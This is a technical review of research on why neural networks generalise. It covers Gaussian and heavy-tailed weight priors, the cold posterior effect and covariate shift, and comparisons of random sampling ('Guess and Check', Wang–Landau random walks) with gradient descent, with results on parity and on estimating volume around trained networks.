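With this architecture, the plain Gaussian was good enough to beat ordinary training on the same images. Wenzel and colleagues' ResNet-20 did better on CIFAR10, reaching 92.22% with ordinary training and augmentation. Augmentation adds the knowledge that a flipped picture of a frog still shows a frog. Fortuin and colleagues discuss the view that this knowledge belongs in the prior, which should favour functions whose labels do not change under such transformations. On that view, explanations that blame augmentation partly overlap with those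 that blame the prior.

Laurence Aitchison had proposed another cause, the careful selection of labels. Suppose the makers of a dataset keep an image only if three people independently give it the same label. The one recorded label is then as much evidence as three, so the learner should count it three times, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), selection explains only part of the cold posterior effect. The experiments in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with selection, data augmentation or the prior alone, so there is probably no single cause.

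Researchers were still looking for alternatives to cooling in 2024, as the title *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* indicates. None of the 2025 and 2026 results described here settles the matter. A cold posterior effect does not by itself show that the Gaussian is a bad prior, since data augmentation or selected labels can also produce the effect.

### Other distributions for the weights

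Izmailov and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian prior in their study with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On the film reviews, they compared a Gaussian of variance 1/40 with a logistic distribution of the same variance, which produces extreme values more often, and with a mixture of two Gaussians. The accuracies were 86.6% for the Gaussian, 86.9% for the logistic and 86.3% for the mixture. Each figure comes from 80 samples in a single run, so the order may be due to chance.

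They also varied the width of the Gaussian, on both CIFAR10 and the reviews. Very narrow priors reduced accuracy and wide ones did little harm, the same asymmetry as in the calculation above. Every width they tried gave better results than ordinary training. They suggest that wide priors favour very confident networks, and that beyond some point the probabilities are already so close to 0 or 1 that further widening changes little. The averaged prediction can still be uncertain, because confident networks give different answers on difficult images. The ResNet-20 variant also contains layers that divide signals by their own size, so the scale of the weights just before such a layer has almost no effect.

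The accuracies were similar even though the data did not override the prior for each weight. Most weights had nearly the same spread in the posterior as in the prior. In the network for reviews, which has far more weights than there are reviews, the prior accounted for most of the variation in the posterior density. Priors of different widths gave very different weights but similar predictions.

To find a better prior, Fortuin and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent without weight decay, so that no prior would influence the result, and studied the weights. In fully connected networks the weights had heavy tails, meaning that very large values occurred more often than in a Gaussian with the same variance. A Laplace distribution fitted them better. Under it, a weight is about 55 times as likely to be more than four standard deviations from zero as under a Gaussian. In convolutional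 networks, which slide small filters over the image, neighbouring weights within a filter tended to have similar values.

They then used these patterns as priors for Bayesian neural networks. In fully connected networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, heavy-tailed priors reduced the error at T = 1 and removed the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors mostly did worse than the Gaussian. A Gaussian prior in which adjacent weights of a filter had a correlation of 0.37 did better there, but the gain was small at T = 1. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR10, the gain was larger at low temperatures, so this prior increased the cold posterior effect. On nine small datasets with numerical targets, no prior was best overall.

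The researchers chose these priors after looking at networks trained on the same kinds of images, which gave the priors an advantage over any chosen beforehand. They took only the general shape of the distribution from those networks, which limits the risk of overfitting. The results suggest that the best prior depends on the architecture and the task, as Fortuin and colleagues conclude, and that a Gaussian is often not the best choice.

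A Gaussian prior over the weights can produce non-Gaussian signals inside a network of ordinary width. The product of two independent Gaussian numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, also has a standard deviation of 1, but it exceeds 4 in size about a hundred times as often as a single Gaussian number does. A deep network repeats such multiplications. *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) cites a proof that the signals become more heavy-tailed with each layer.

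### Inputs that never varied in training

In the experiments so far, the test data came from the same source as the training data. When the sources differ, a Gaussian prior can greatly reduce accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR10 networks on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. The Bayesian average fell to 70.91% accuracy, slightly below the 71.04% of a single trained network and well below the 76.99% of an average of 50 trained networks.

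Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found the reason in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (value zero), so the weights applied to them have no effect on any training output. The likelihood therefore does not depend on those weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise then brightens the corners of a test image, the network multiplies it by weights drawn at random from the prior. When 100 such pixels each have the value 0.5, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 5σ to the input of each unit in the first hidden layer, where σ is the prior standard deviation of each weight. Weight decay instead drives these weights to zero during training, so noise in the corners has no effect.

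The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training images, even if no single pixel is. The likelihood then does not constrain one direction in each unit's weights. In the worst case reported, with strongly pixelated CIFAR10 images, a Bayesian ResNet-20 was 44% accurate and a single trained network was 69% accurate. On clean images, the Bayesian network was more than five percentage points more accurate than the single network.

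No amount of further data from the same source would correct this. The unused weights add nothing to λ, because λ depends only on the loss on that source. If we also want the network to work on images with bright corners, those weights must be close to zero, and this adds to the description length C in Bushnaq's bound. How much it adds depends on the distribution of the weights, which has no effect on λ here.

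The researchers then gave the first layer a Gaussian prior with covariance matrix αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. This prior allows large weights in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but gives the weights a variance of only ε in directions where the inputs never vary. It uses the training images but not their labels. The prior improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption, especially noise, and made the Bayesian networks competitive with averages of separately trained networks. On CIFAR10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian networks still did worse than a single trained network. Heavy-tailed Laplace and Student-t priors did not solve the problem, because they also give random values to the unused weights. Cooling to T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but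 made little difference on average.

### Weight decay and short formulas

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so we can also ask which functions it favours. Mingard (2025) answers this in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, for a small network whose weights correspond directly to a logical formula. The inputs are 0 or 1, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks for one combination of conditions, such as "A and not B". A weight of 1 means that the input must be 1, −1 means that it must be 0, and 0 means that it can be either. The network outputs 1 if the inputs match the combination for any selected unit, but it can also reverse all its outputs.

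The formula "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" mentions an input four times, so it needs four non-zero weights in the first layer. Each of these weights is 1 or −1, so the sum of their squares is the length of the formula. A weight-decay penalty of strength s multiplies the probability of a formula of length N by e^(−sN). Many formulas compute the same function. If the shortest one, of length K, contributes most of the function's probability, weight decay multiplies that probability by roughly e^(−sK). This approximation holds only if the penalty is strong enough, because long formulas far outnumber short ones.

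Mingard sampled seven-input networks that fitted between 16 and 96 of the 128 input combinations, and tested them on the rest. For one set of target functions, the output showed whether the number of ones among the first k inputs was odd. In the shortest formula for such a function, inputs appear k × 2^(k−1) times, or 32 times for k = 4. Weight decay improved test accuracy for k up to 4. In one run with k = 4, the network found exactly the shortest formula, which consists of eight combinations of inputs. For larger k, the shortest formula is long, and weight decay could not make up for the function's very small volume.

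We can also read this result as a change of prior. The values of e^(−sw²) at −1, 0 and 1 lie on a Gaussian curve, so strengthening weight decay is like narrowing a Gaussian prior. In this network, a narrower prior produces more zero weights and therefore shorter formulas. But in a ReLU network without biases, narrowing the Gaussian does not change the volume of any labelling, and no weight drawn from a continuous Gaussian is exactly zero. Mingard's result therefore shows how weight decay can favour simple functions, but it does not apply directly to ordinary networks.

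### How much depends on the Gaussian itself

A change to the prior over the weights can also be described as a change to the architecture. To give the weights another distribution, we can draw independent Gaussian numbers, turn them into the desired weights by a fixed rule, and count that rule as part of the architecture. For example, the covariance αΣ + εI gives the same prior over functions as an ordinary Gaussian in a network that first multiplies its inputs by the square root of that matrix, which shrinks the directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Correlated filters are equivalent to independent filters that the network blurs before using them. Whether a Gaussian is a good starting guess therefore depends on the map that turns its draws into functions.

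The experiments show how much predictions change when researchers replace the Gaussian and keep the rest of a standard architecture. On film reviews, results with the three priors differed by 0.6 points. Inception and the plain network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 differed by 33 points. The comparison is only rough because the tasks and training methods differ, but it agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' conclusion that the architecture matters more than the details of the prior over weights. The priors they compared were all centred on zero, with independent weights and similar widths. The distribution matters a great deal for very wide priors in tanh networks and for weights that the training data leave free.

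None of these experiments sampled the posterior of a transformer, the architecture in Bushnaq's original question. For the networks that researchers have sampled, a Gaussian prior is usually adequate on data from the same source as the training data, mainly because the architecture turns many different weight distributions into similar predictions.

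## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

A Bayesian learner chooses among the functions that fit its data by their volume alone, whereas gradient descent could favour some functions for other reasons. If volume explains why trained networks generalise, then a method that selects functions only by volume should generalise about as well.

### What the volume hypothesis predicts

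Guess and Check replaces gradient descent with random sampling. It draws all the weights from the prior and checks whether the network labels every training example correctly, repeating until one draw does. The result is a random sample from all the weight settings that fit the training data, in proportion to their prior probability. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that generalise well take up most of the volume of those that fit. If this is true, gradient descent needs no special bias towards good solutions, because most of the solutions it could reach are good.

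Pakman and colleagues summarise an argument for why Guess and Check can generalise, crediting it to Berchenko and to Buzaglo and colleagues. Suppose the correct function has volume p. Guess and Check then takes 1/p attempts on average to draw it, unless a wrong function passes the check first. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of all inputs fits n random training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. The chance that such a function passes before the correct one is drawn is therefore at most (1 − ε)^n / p, a bound in which the number of weights does not appear. If p is one in a million and ε is 0.1, then 175 examples are enough to bring this chance below 1%.

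However, the argument depends on p and does not explain why the correct function should have a large volume. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a function generalises depends on the task as well as the network. Guess and Check can therefore test whether volume is enough to produce good generalisation, but it cannot show why functions that generalise well have a large volume.

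The test also takes a great deal of computation. Guess and Check needs 1/P attempts on average, where P is the total volume of the settings that fit. For two classes, a learner that guesses every label at random fits 16 images once in 65,536 attempts and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. For 10,000 handwritten digits, the estimate of P described earlier was about 10⁻⁶²⁰, so researchers must either work with a few dozen images or estimate the probabilities indirectly.

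### Comparing trained networks with a Bayesian learner

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse, the critic of singular learning theory, took the indirect approach in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They ran the training a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once the network made no training errors, and recorded the labels it then gave to 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label these images. The share of runs that ended in a given labelling estimates how likely gradient descent is to produce it.

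The researchers estimated the Bayesian probabilities using the Gaussian approximation for very wide networks described earlier. If the two labels are −1 and 1, a formula gives the posterior distribution of the 100 test outputs. They drew a million samples from this distribution and converted each output to a label by its sign.

The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The probability of each under gradient descent was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the Bayesian learner, while the average labelling has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Bayesian learner. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures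 of clothing, for a text network on film reviews, and for several variants of gradient descent.

The agreement is less surprising than the large number of possible labellings makes it seem. In these experiments, errors on different test images were almost independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is roughly the product of the probabilities for single images. Two methods that mislabel the same few images about equally often will therefore give whole labellings similar probabilities. Even so, the result is evidence that choosing by volume alone is enough for an error below 2% on this task.

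The agreement was much weaker when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The Bayesian learner had an error of 5.80% and gradient descent 13.4%. Labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the volume of a function from its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. If the volumes of two functions differ by many orders of magnitude, the function with the larger volume probably also has the larger basin. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so other influences on gradient descent matter more. With correct labels, the agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

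The error also depended on the settings of the training algorithm. With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, it was 1.13% when each step used 32 images and 2.67% when each step used 512. Volume can't explain this difference because it is the same in both cases. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. They want to explain why networks generalise at all, and treat fine-tuning as a separate question. A more serious limitation is that the Bayesian calculation assumes infinitely wide networks, as Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, point out.

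### Guessing weights for a handful of images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, named the volume hypothesis and ran Guess and Check on real networks. They used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. According to the slides for a talk on the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need*, this network can fit its training images while mislabelling all 10,000 test images. Good test accuracy was therefore not guaranteed, but the accuracy of Guess and Check came close to that of gradient descent.

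Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already fits its training images lowers the loss without changing any label. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights of each layer, recalculated the loss, and sorted the networks into bins by that loss. Guess and Check matched gradient descent within a bin. According to the slides, gradient descent would do "much much better" without the bins, because most of the guessed networks had a high normalised loss. Agreement within bins is weak support for the volume hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns all the settings that fit the data, and a bin with a low loss holds only a small and untypical part of their volume.

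For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best network so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This suggests that gradients are not essential for good generalisation but, as noted in the slides, it does not test the volume hypothesis directly. A search that improves a network step by step does not sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

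Peleg and Hein traced the apparently similar accuracy of gradient descent and Guess and Check to the starting weights. Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, they trained 2,000 LeNets by gradient descent to tell the two digits apart, and found another 2,000 by Guess and Check. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for Guess and Check. They then switched to Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that gives a layer smaller weights when its units have more inputs. The accuracy of gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while that of Guess and Check, which does not depend on the scale of the weights, stayed about the same.

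Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and gradients are close to zero as soon as the network labels the training images correctly. Training then nearly stops, with the boundary between the two classes still close to some of the training images. The earlier comparison was therefore between random networks and networks that gradient descent had barely improved after they first fitted the data.

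Peleg and Hein also questioned comparing networks within bins, because the result can depend on how the outputs are normalised. They divided the difference between the network's two outputs by the fastest rate at which that difference changed as the image changed, which roughly measures how far an image is from the boundary. Within the same bin, wider guessed networks then did worse than narrow ones, whereas they had done better with the earlier normalisation. Peleg and Hein therefore relied mainly on average test accuracy.

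They also started gradient descent from networks found by Guess and Check that already fitted the training images. Training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the results resembled those from ordinary starting weights. In this setting, then, the best solutions occupy only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the training data, and gradient descent moves towards them. Volume still accounts for much of the generalisation. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Guess and Check achieved about 70% of gradient descent's improvement over that, though it made more than four times as many errors.

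In LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks, wider layers improved the results of gradient descent but left those of Guess and Check almost unchanged, apart from a slight gain for narrow LeNets on CIFAR10. Width also did not change the probability that a random network fitted the training images. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from gradient descent. Extra layers consistently made Guess and Check worse, and gradient descent worse or no better. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Because both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because their training sets had at most 32 images and deep networks are known to do well with plenty of data.

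### Random walks that measure volume

To study larger training sets, researchers borrowed an algorithm from physics. Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced it in 2001 to estimate how many states of a physical system have each energy, even when some energies are extremely rare. The researchers applied it to neural networks by treating each setting of the weights as a state and the network's accuracy on the training and test images as the energy.

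Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If we flipped weights at random, we would almost never meet a setting that fits the training data. But if a random walk avoided each combination of A and Q in proportion to g, it would visit them all equally often. Since g is unknown at first, the algorithm learns it during the walk:

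1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination, set a visit counter for each combination to zero, and choose a factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by f, and add one to its counter.
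5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the counters are nearly equal, for instance until the lowest is above 80% of the average. Then reset the counters, replace f with its square root, and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 settings have one combination of accuracies, the last has another, and each step proposes one of the 1,000 at random. If the walk accepted every proposal, it would spend 0.1% of its time at the rare setting. Once the estimates of g have a ratio of 999 to 1, the walk accepts every proposed move to the rare setting but only one in 999 proposed moves away from it. It then spends half its time there, so the counters are equal. The ratio of the estimates gives the relative volume of the two combinations without counting settings.

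Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach for networks with continuous weights in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, which was published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the loss as the system's energy. For the larger networks, they moved all the weights at once by simulating the atoms' motion. At each training loss, they looked for the test result with the largest volume, and so the highest entropy (the logarithm of volume). They compared this with the average test result of gradient descent at the same training loss.

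| Task | Training examples | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Telling two spirals of points apart | 40 | 116 in the smallest network |
| Predicting house prices | 730 | 6,661 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 250 | 362 |
| Predicting a property of polymers | about 450 | 38,501 |

On the first three tasks, the solutions with the most volume generally had better test results than the solutions found by gradient descent. On the polymers, they were slightly better or about equal. High-volume solutions also had a strong advantage in a ten-layer residual network with 43,604 weights, trained on 2,500 CIFAR10 images. Yang and colleagues checked the volume estimates by letting the simulated atoms of the digit network move at a low temperature. The network's test accuracy slowly rose to the value predicted from those estimates.

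They also varied the width of networks that learned a numerical function from 250 points. They compared sampling with Adam because plain stochastic gradient descent did much worse. Sampling's advantage shrank as the networks grew and was gone at 1,000 units per layer, the largest network in the study, with more than a million weights. Equal performance at that size still fits the volume hypothesis, which needs only that sampling does about as well as training. But the result gives no reason to expect sampling to beat gradient descent in large networks.

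Some of the other tests provide little evidence about highly overparameterised networks. The digit network had 1.4 weights for every training image, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had 33. In the polymer test, the researchers kept most of a pretrained language model fixed and sampled only the weights of its final part. The model had already learned from about five million descriptions of polymers, so the result concerns only the last stage of the task.

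### Whether more data closes the gap

Pakman and colleagues proposed that training set size explains why Peleg and Hein found evidence against the volume hypothesis while Yang and colleagues found evidence for it. They tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using all ten classes and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 binary weights. They also tested a deeper version with a second convolutional layer and a wider one with 151,862 weights.

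Several random walks ran at once, each over its own overlapping range of accuracies, and sometimes exchanged networks so that none became stuck. The slowest case took 645 hours. The researchers used the estimates of g to find the test accuracy with the largest volume among networks that labelled every training image correctly. Because the volume falls steeply on both sides of this value, Guess and Check would almost certainly find a network with a test accuracy near it. They compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by a version of gradient descent for binary weights.

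With the base network and 30 MNIST images, random sampling reached 28.5% accuracy and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 300 images they reached 66.6% and 83.2%, and with 600 images 75.0% and 88.5%. The next table gives gradient descent's lead in percentage points for all the networks. The first number in each cell is for gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and the second is for stochastic gradient descent on small batches.

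| Images and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 / 27.4 | 16.6 / 11.7 | 13.5 / 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 / 16.7 | 8.3 / 6.5 | 12.6 / 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 / 27.1 | 15.4 / 14.9 | 11.9 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 / 24.6 | 14.4 / 7.3 | 9.1 / 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 / 17.5 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 5.4 / 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 / 25.6 | 15.5 / 14.9 | 11.5 / 11.7 |

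The lead shrank in all twelve comparisons as the number of images rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600 images, it grew in four of them: both kinds of training in the deeper network on MNIST, and stochastic gradient descent in the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST. Three of these increases are about a point or less, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. The fourth, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, is larger, but those runs varied by four to six points.

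Percentage points can exaggerate how far the methods converge, because any two methods that approach 100% accuracy must also approach each other, so it helps to compare the numbers of errors. With 30 MNIST images, the base network found by sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained on all the images at once. With 600 images, it made 2.2 times as many. This ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. The evidence that sampling catches up is therefore clearer for pictures of clothing than for digits.

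Training set size also cannot fully explain the earlier disagreement. Yang and colleagues found an advantage for volume with only 40 points on the spirals and with 250 digit images, while Pakman and colleagues still found a clear lead for gradient descent with 300 digit images. In that case, Pakman and colleagues' base network had about 250 weights per image, compared with 1.4 in Yang and colleagues' digit network, so the ratio of examples to weights may matter more than the number of examples.

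The studies also used different criteria for a good fit. Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, accepted any network that made no training errors. Yang and colleagues compared networks with the same low training loss and kept each weight within a limited range. With limited weights, a network can reach a low loss only if its outputs for the correct labels are clearly larger than its other outputs, which rules out many networks that barely fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues had already found that guessed networks with a lower normalised loss did better on new images.

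Pakman and colleagues stress that binary weights and moderate sizes made their measurements possible, and that ordinary networks have continuous weights. Their largest training set had 600 images, about 1% of the full MNIST set. In these experiments, more data usually narrowed the percentage-point gap between sampling and gradient descent, but sampling never overtook gradient descent.

### Width and depth in a model that can be solved

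Experiments with such small training sets cannot show what happens as networks become very wide or very deep. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems about these limits for matrix factorisation, a general form of the table-filling problem described earlier. The learner sees some measurements of the table, such as single entries, and represents the table as a product of d matrices, one for each layer of a network of depth d. The network's width, k, is the number of rows or columns in the inner matrices. A nonlinear function may act between the layers. The correct table has low rank, which means it contains few independent patterns.

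The first theorem shows that Guess and Check approaches chance performance as the width k grows with the depth and the measurements fixed. Its probability of finding a good solution converges to the probability that a single random draw is good, whether or not that draw fits the measurements. The theorem holds for linear networks and for activation functions such as tanh, where changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output. For a Gaussian prior, the two probabilities differ by at most a constant divided by √k.

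With two linear layers, each entry of the table is a sum of k products of random weights. When k is large, these sums behave like independent Gaussian numbers. If the training data include 15 of the 25 entries in a table with five rows and five columns, the other ten are still random, because independent numbers carry no information about one another. Low-rank tables are among the solutions, but they take up almost none of the volume.

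Gradient descent can succeed in the same situation. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about two linear layers. If the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank table, gradient descent from very small random weights comes close to the correct table with high probability. Together, the two results prove that in some cases a network needs gradient descent to generalise. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, nobody had proved this before.

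The theorem about width is compatible with Watanabe's results, even though a product of matrices has a low learning coefficient when the correct table has a low rank. Watanabe's results describe a fixed network as the number of examples grows, whereas Alexander and colleagues widen the network while keeping the same examples. A low learning coefficient therefore does not tell us how many examples are enough for a very wide network.

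The theorem also does not contradict the good results that Mingard and colleagues found for infinitely wide networks. In matrix factorisation, the columns of the table are a network's outputs for non-overlapping inputs, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In a very wide network with an activation function like tanh, the outputs for such inputs are independent. Two images of the digit 7, however, share many bright pixels, so a random network tends to give them similar outputs at any width. The training images therefore provide information about the test images, and the accuracy of very wide image classifiers need not fall to chance.

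The second theorem concerns depth. It applies to linear layers with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the product of the layers has size 1. The correct table must have rank one, and the measurements must again roughly preserve the size of low-rank tables. If Guess and Check accepts any draw with a training loss below some threshold, the chance that the test loss exceeds a fixed multiple of that threshold is at most a constant divided by the depth d, so it approaches zero as depth grows.

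Depth helps because a product of many random matrices comes close to rank one. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the differences multiply. If each layer stretched the strongest direction 1.5 times as much as the next, 20 layers would stretch it more than 3,000 times as much. Nearly all the volume then corresponds to tables close to rank one, and the measurements are enough to pick out the correct one. The deep linear network's strong prior suits this task because the theorem assumes that the correct table has rank one.

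Alexander and colleagues also ran experiments on five-by-five tables of rank one, with 15 measurements. Guess and Check did worse as the networks got wider and better as they got deeper, up to ten layers. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less so with a variant of the ReLU. The trend with depth is the reverse of what Peleg and Hein saw in image classifiers. The theorems contain unspecified constants and require a sufficiently wide or deep network. They also use different priors, since only the depth theorem rescales the product. The width theorem keeps the threshold for the training loss constant as the network grows, so it doesn't rule out that a much stricter threshold could make sampling work at any given width.

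### Solutions that gradient descent cannot find

Gradient descent might do better than volume predicts, but it can also do much worse, because it may be unable to find a function that has enough volume for a Bayesian learner to prefer. The standard example is parity. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the numbers at s fixed positions.

Parity is easy to represent, and easy to learn with the right method. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that a network with one hidden layer of s + 1 ReLUs can compute it exactly. If we don't know which positions count, each example gives us one linear equation about them, modulo 2. We can solve these equations by elimination, using a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

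A Bayesian learner could also learn parity. Suppose that s and d are both 100. The network then has 101 hidden units and 10,302 weights and biases. If 20 bits are enough to specify each of them, parity has a volume of at least 2^(−206,040), which is vastly larger than the average volume of a function of 100 such inputs, 2 to the power −2¹⁰⁰. By the earlier argument about Guess and Check, about 1.4 million examples would make an error above 10% unlikely, although there are 10³⁰ possible inputs. Parity's relatively large volume helps a learner that can compare all the functions, but it does not provide a practical way of finding the right one, because Guess and Check might need 2^(206,040) attempts to find a solution.

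Gradient descent does not provide one either. Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights fails on any particular parity function with enough relevant positions, unless the number of steps, or another setting such as the width, is exponentially large in s. Their version of gradient descent adds a little random noise at each step and uses a loss that measures how closely the output follows the correct answer. Earlier results, starting with Michael Kearns's in 1998, had shown only that some parity function must be hard for each such method.

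The gradient is too small to guide training. For each hidden unit, it depends on the correlation between the correct answer and whether the unit is active. Changing one relevant input always reverses the correct answer but seldom switches a unit that adds up many inputs, so the positive and negative contributions almost cancel. Shoshani and Shamir show that the square of this correlation, averaged over Gaussian weights, is below 6e^(−s/4). For s = 200, a typical correlation is therefore at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. An estimate from m examples has a random error of roughly 1/√m, so detecting such a correlation would take around 10²¹ examples, and without detecting it, training moves the weights at random.

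Whether gradient descent fails to learn parities depends on the network and its starting weights. Other researchers have designed special networks that can learn any parity because gradient descent carries out the elimination method in them. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) finds that the choice of starting weights can determine whether gradient descent learns parities of all or almost all the inputs. The proof by Shoshani and Shamir covers networks with one hidden layer. At ordinary settings, it applies to parities with hundreds of relevant inputs, though in practice training fails with far fewer.

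Gradient descent can fail even when it doesn't get stuck in valleys where the loss is too high, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They study tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in a branching tree. Each node multiplies the signals it receives and adds up the products with adjustable weights. These networks can compute parity and any other logical formula that uses each input once. The paper proves that if such a network can represent the correct function, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights for its function is also a global minimum. From any other point, there is a path to a lower loss that never goes uphill. The main theorems were checked by computer.

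Parity is hard to learn because the loss is nearly flat around a half-learned solution. The loss can still decrease from there, but with n inputs it falls by at most roughly the distance moved to the power n/2. With 40 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 10⁻²⁰. Furman and colleagues suspect that similar flat regions make other functions hard to learn, but they have worked out only the case of parity.

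Parity came up as an objection in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Bushnaq, Vaintrob and another researcher, Kaarel. Bushnaq had argued in slides that simple functions take up exponentially more volume, so fitting a large network by gradient descent roughly imitates an ideal Bayesian learner. Vaintrob replied that gradient descent must reach a solution through a series of small changes, each building on the last. He even said that the solution a Bayesian learner would prefer is never learnable in interesting practical cases. Bushnaq agreed that it matters whether training can find a solution, and described the slides as a simplified first account.

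In the experiment on even and odd digits, gradient descent and the Bayesian learner mostly produced the same labels, which limits how broadly Vaintrob's claim can apply. But Mingard and colleagues compared only the labels of 100 images, and two networks can produce the same labels through different internal calculations. Vaintrob's claim was about those calculations. He suggested that a language model could solve parity using what it has learned about language and logic, without ever finding the most compact solution.

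Furman and colleagues point out that any argument that gradient descent learns every function a network can represent must be wrong, because it would also apply to parity. A correct explanation of successful training has to use some property that practical tasks have and parity lacks.

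## Measurements of volume around trained networks

Random sampling works only with small training sets, because almost no random network fits a large one. To study bigger networks, researchers train a network with gradient descent and then estimate the volume around it.

### Measuring along random directions

Measuring the volume around a trained network requires a rule for which nearby networks count as equivalent to it. One option is to accept every network whose training loss stays below a limit. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, mostly compare the two networks' predictions instead. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and accept an average divergence of up to 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

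The procedure then picks many random directions in weight space. Along each one, it moves in a straight line from the trained network and records the distance r at which the rule first fails. If the network has d weights, the geometric volume of the region is the volume of a ball of radius 1 multiplied by the average of r^d over all directions. This volume is often infinite, for instance because the weights on a pixel that is always black can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the points on each line by their density under the Gaussian used to initialise the network. The result is the probability that a random untrained network falls inside the region.

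With a practical number of directions, the estimate is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with radius 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A random direction has a small component along every axis, so the short axes keep r to about 1.41 in practically every direction. But a ball of the same volume would have a radius of 10. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7.07 to the power of a million, a number with roughly 850,000 digits. The average over all directions would be correct, because directions close to the long axes have an enormous r^d, but no feasible sample contains one.

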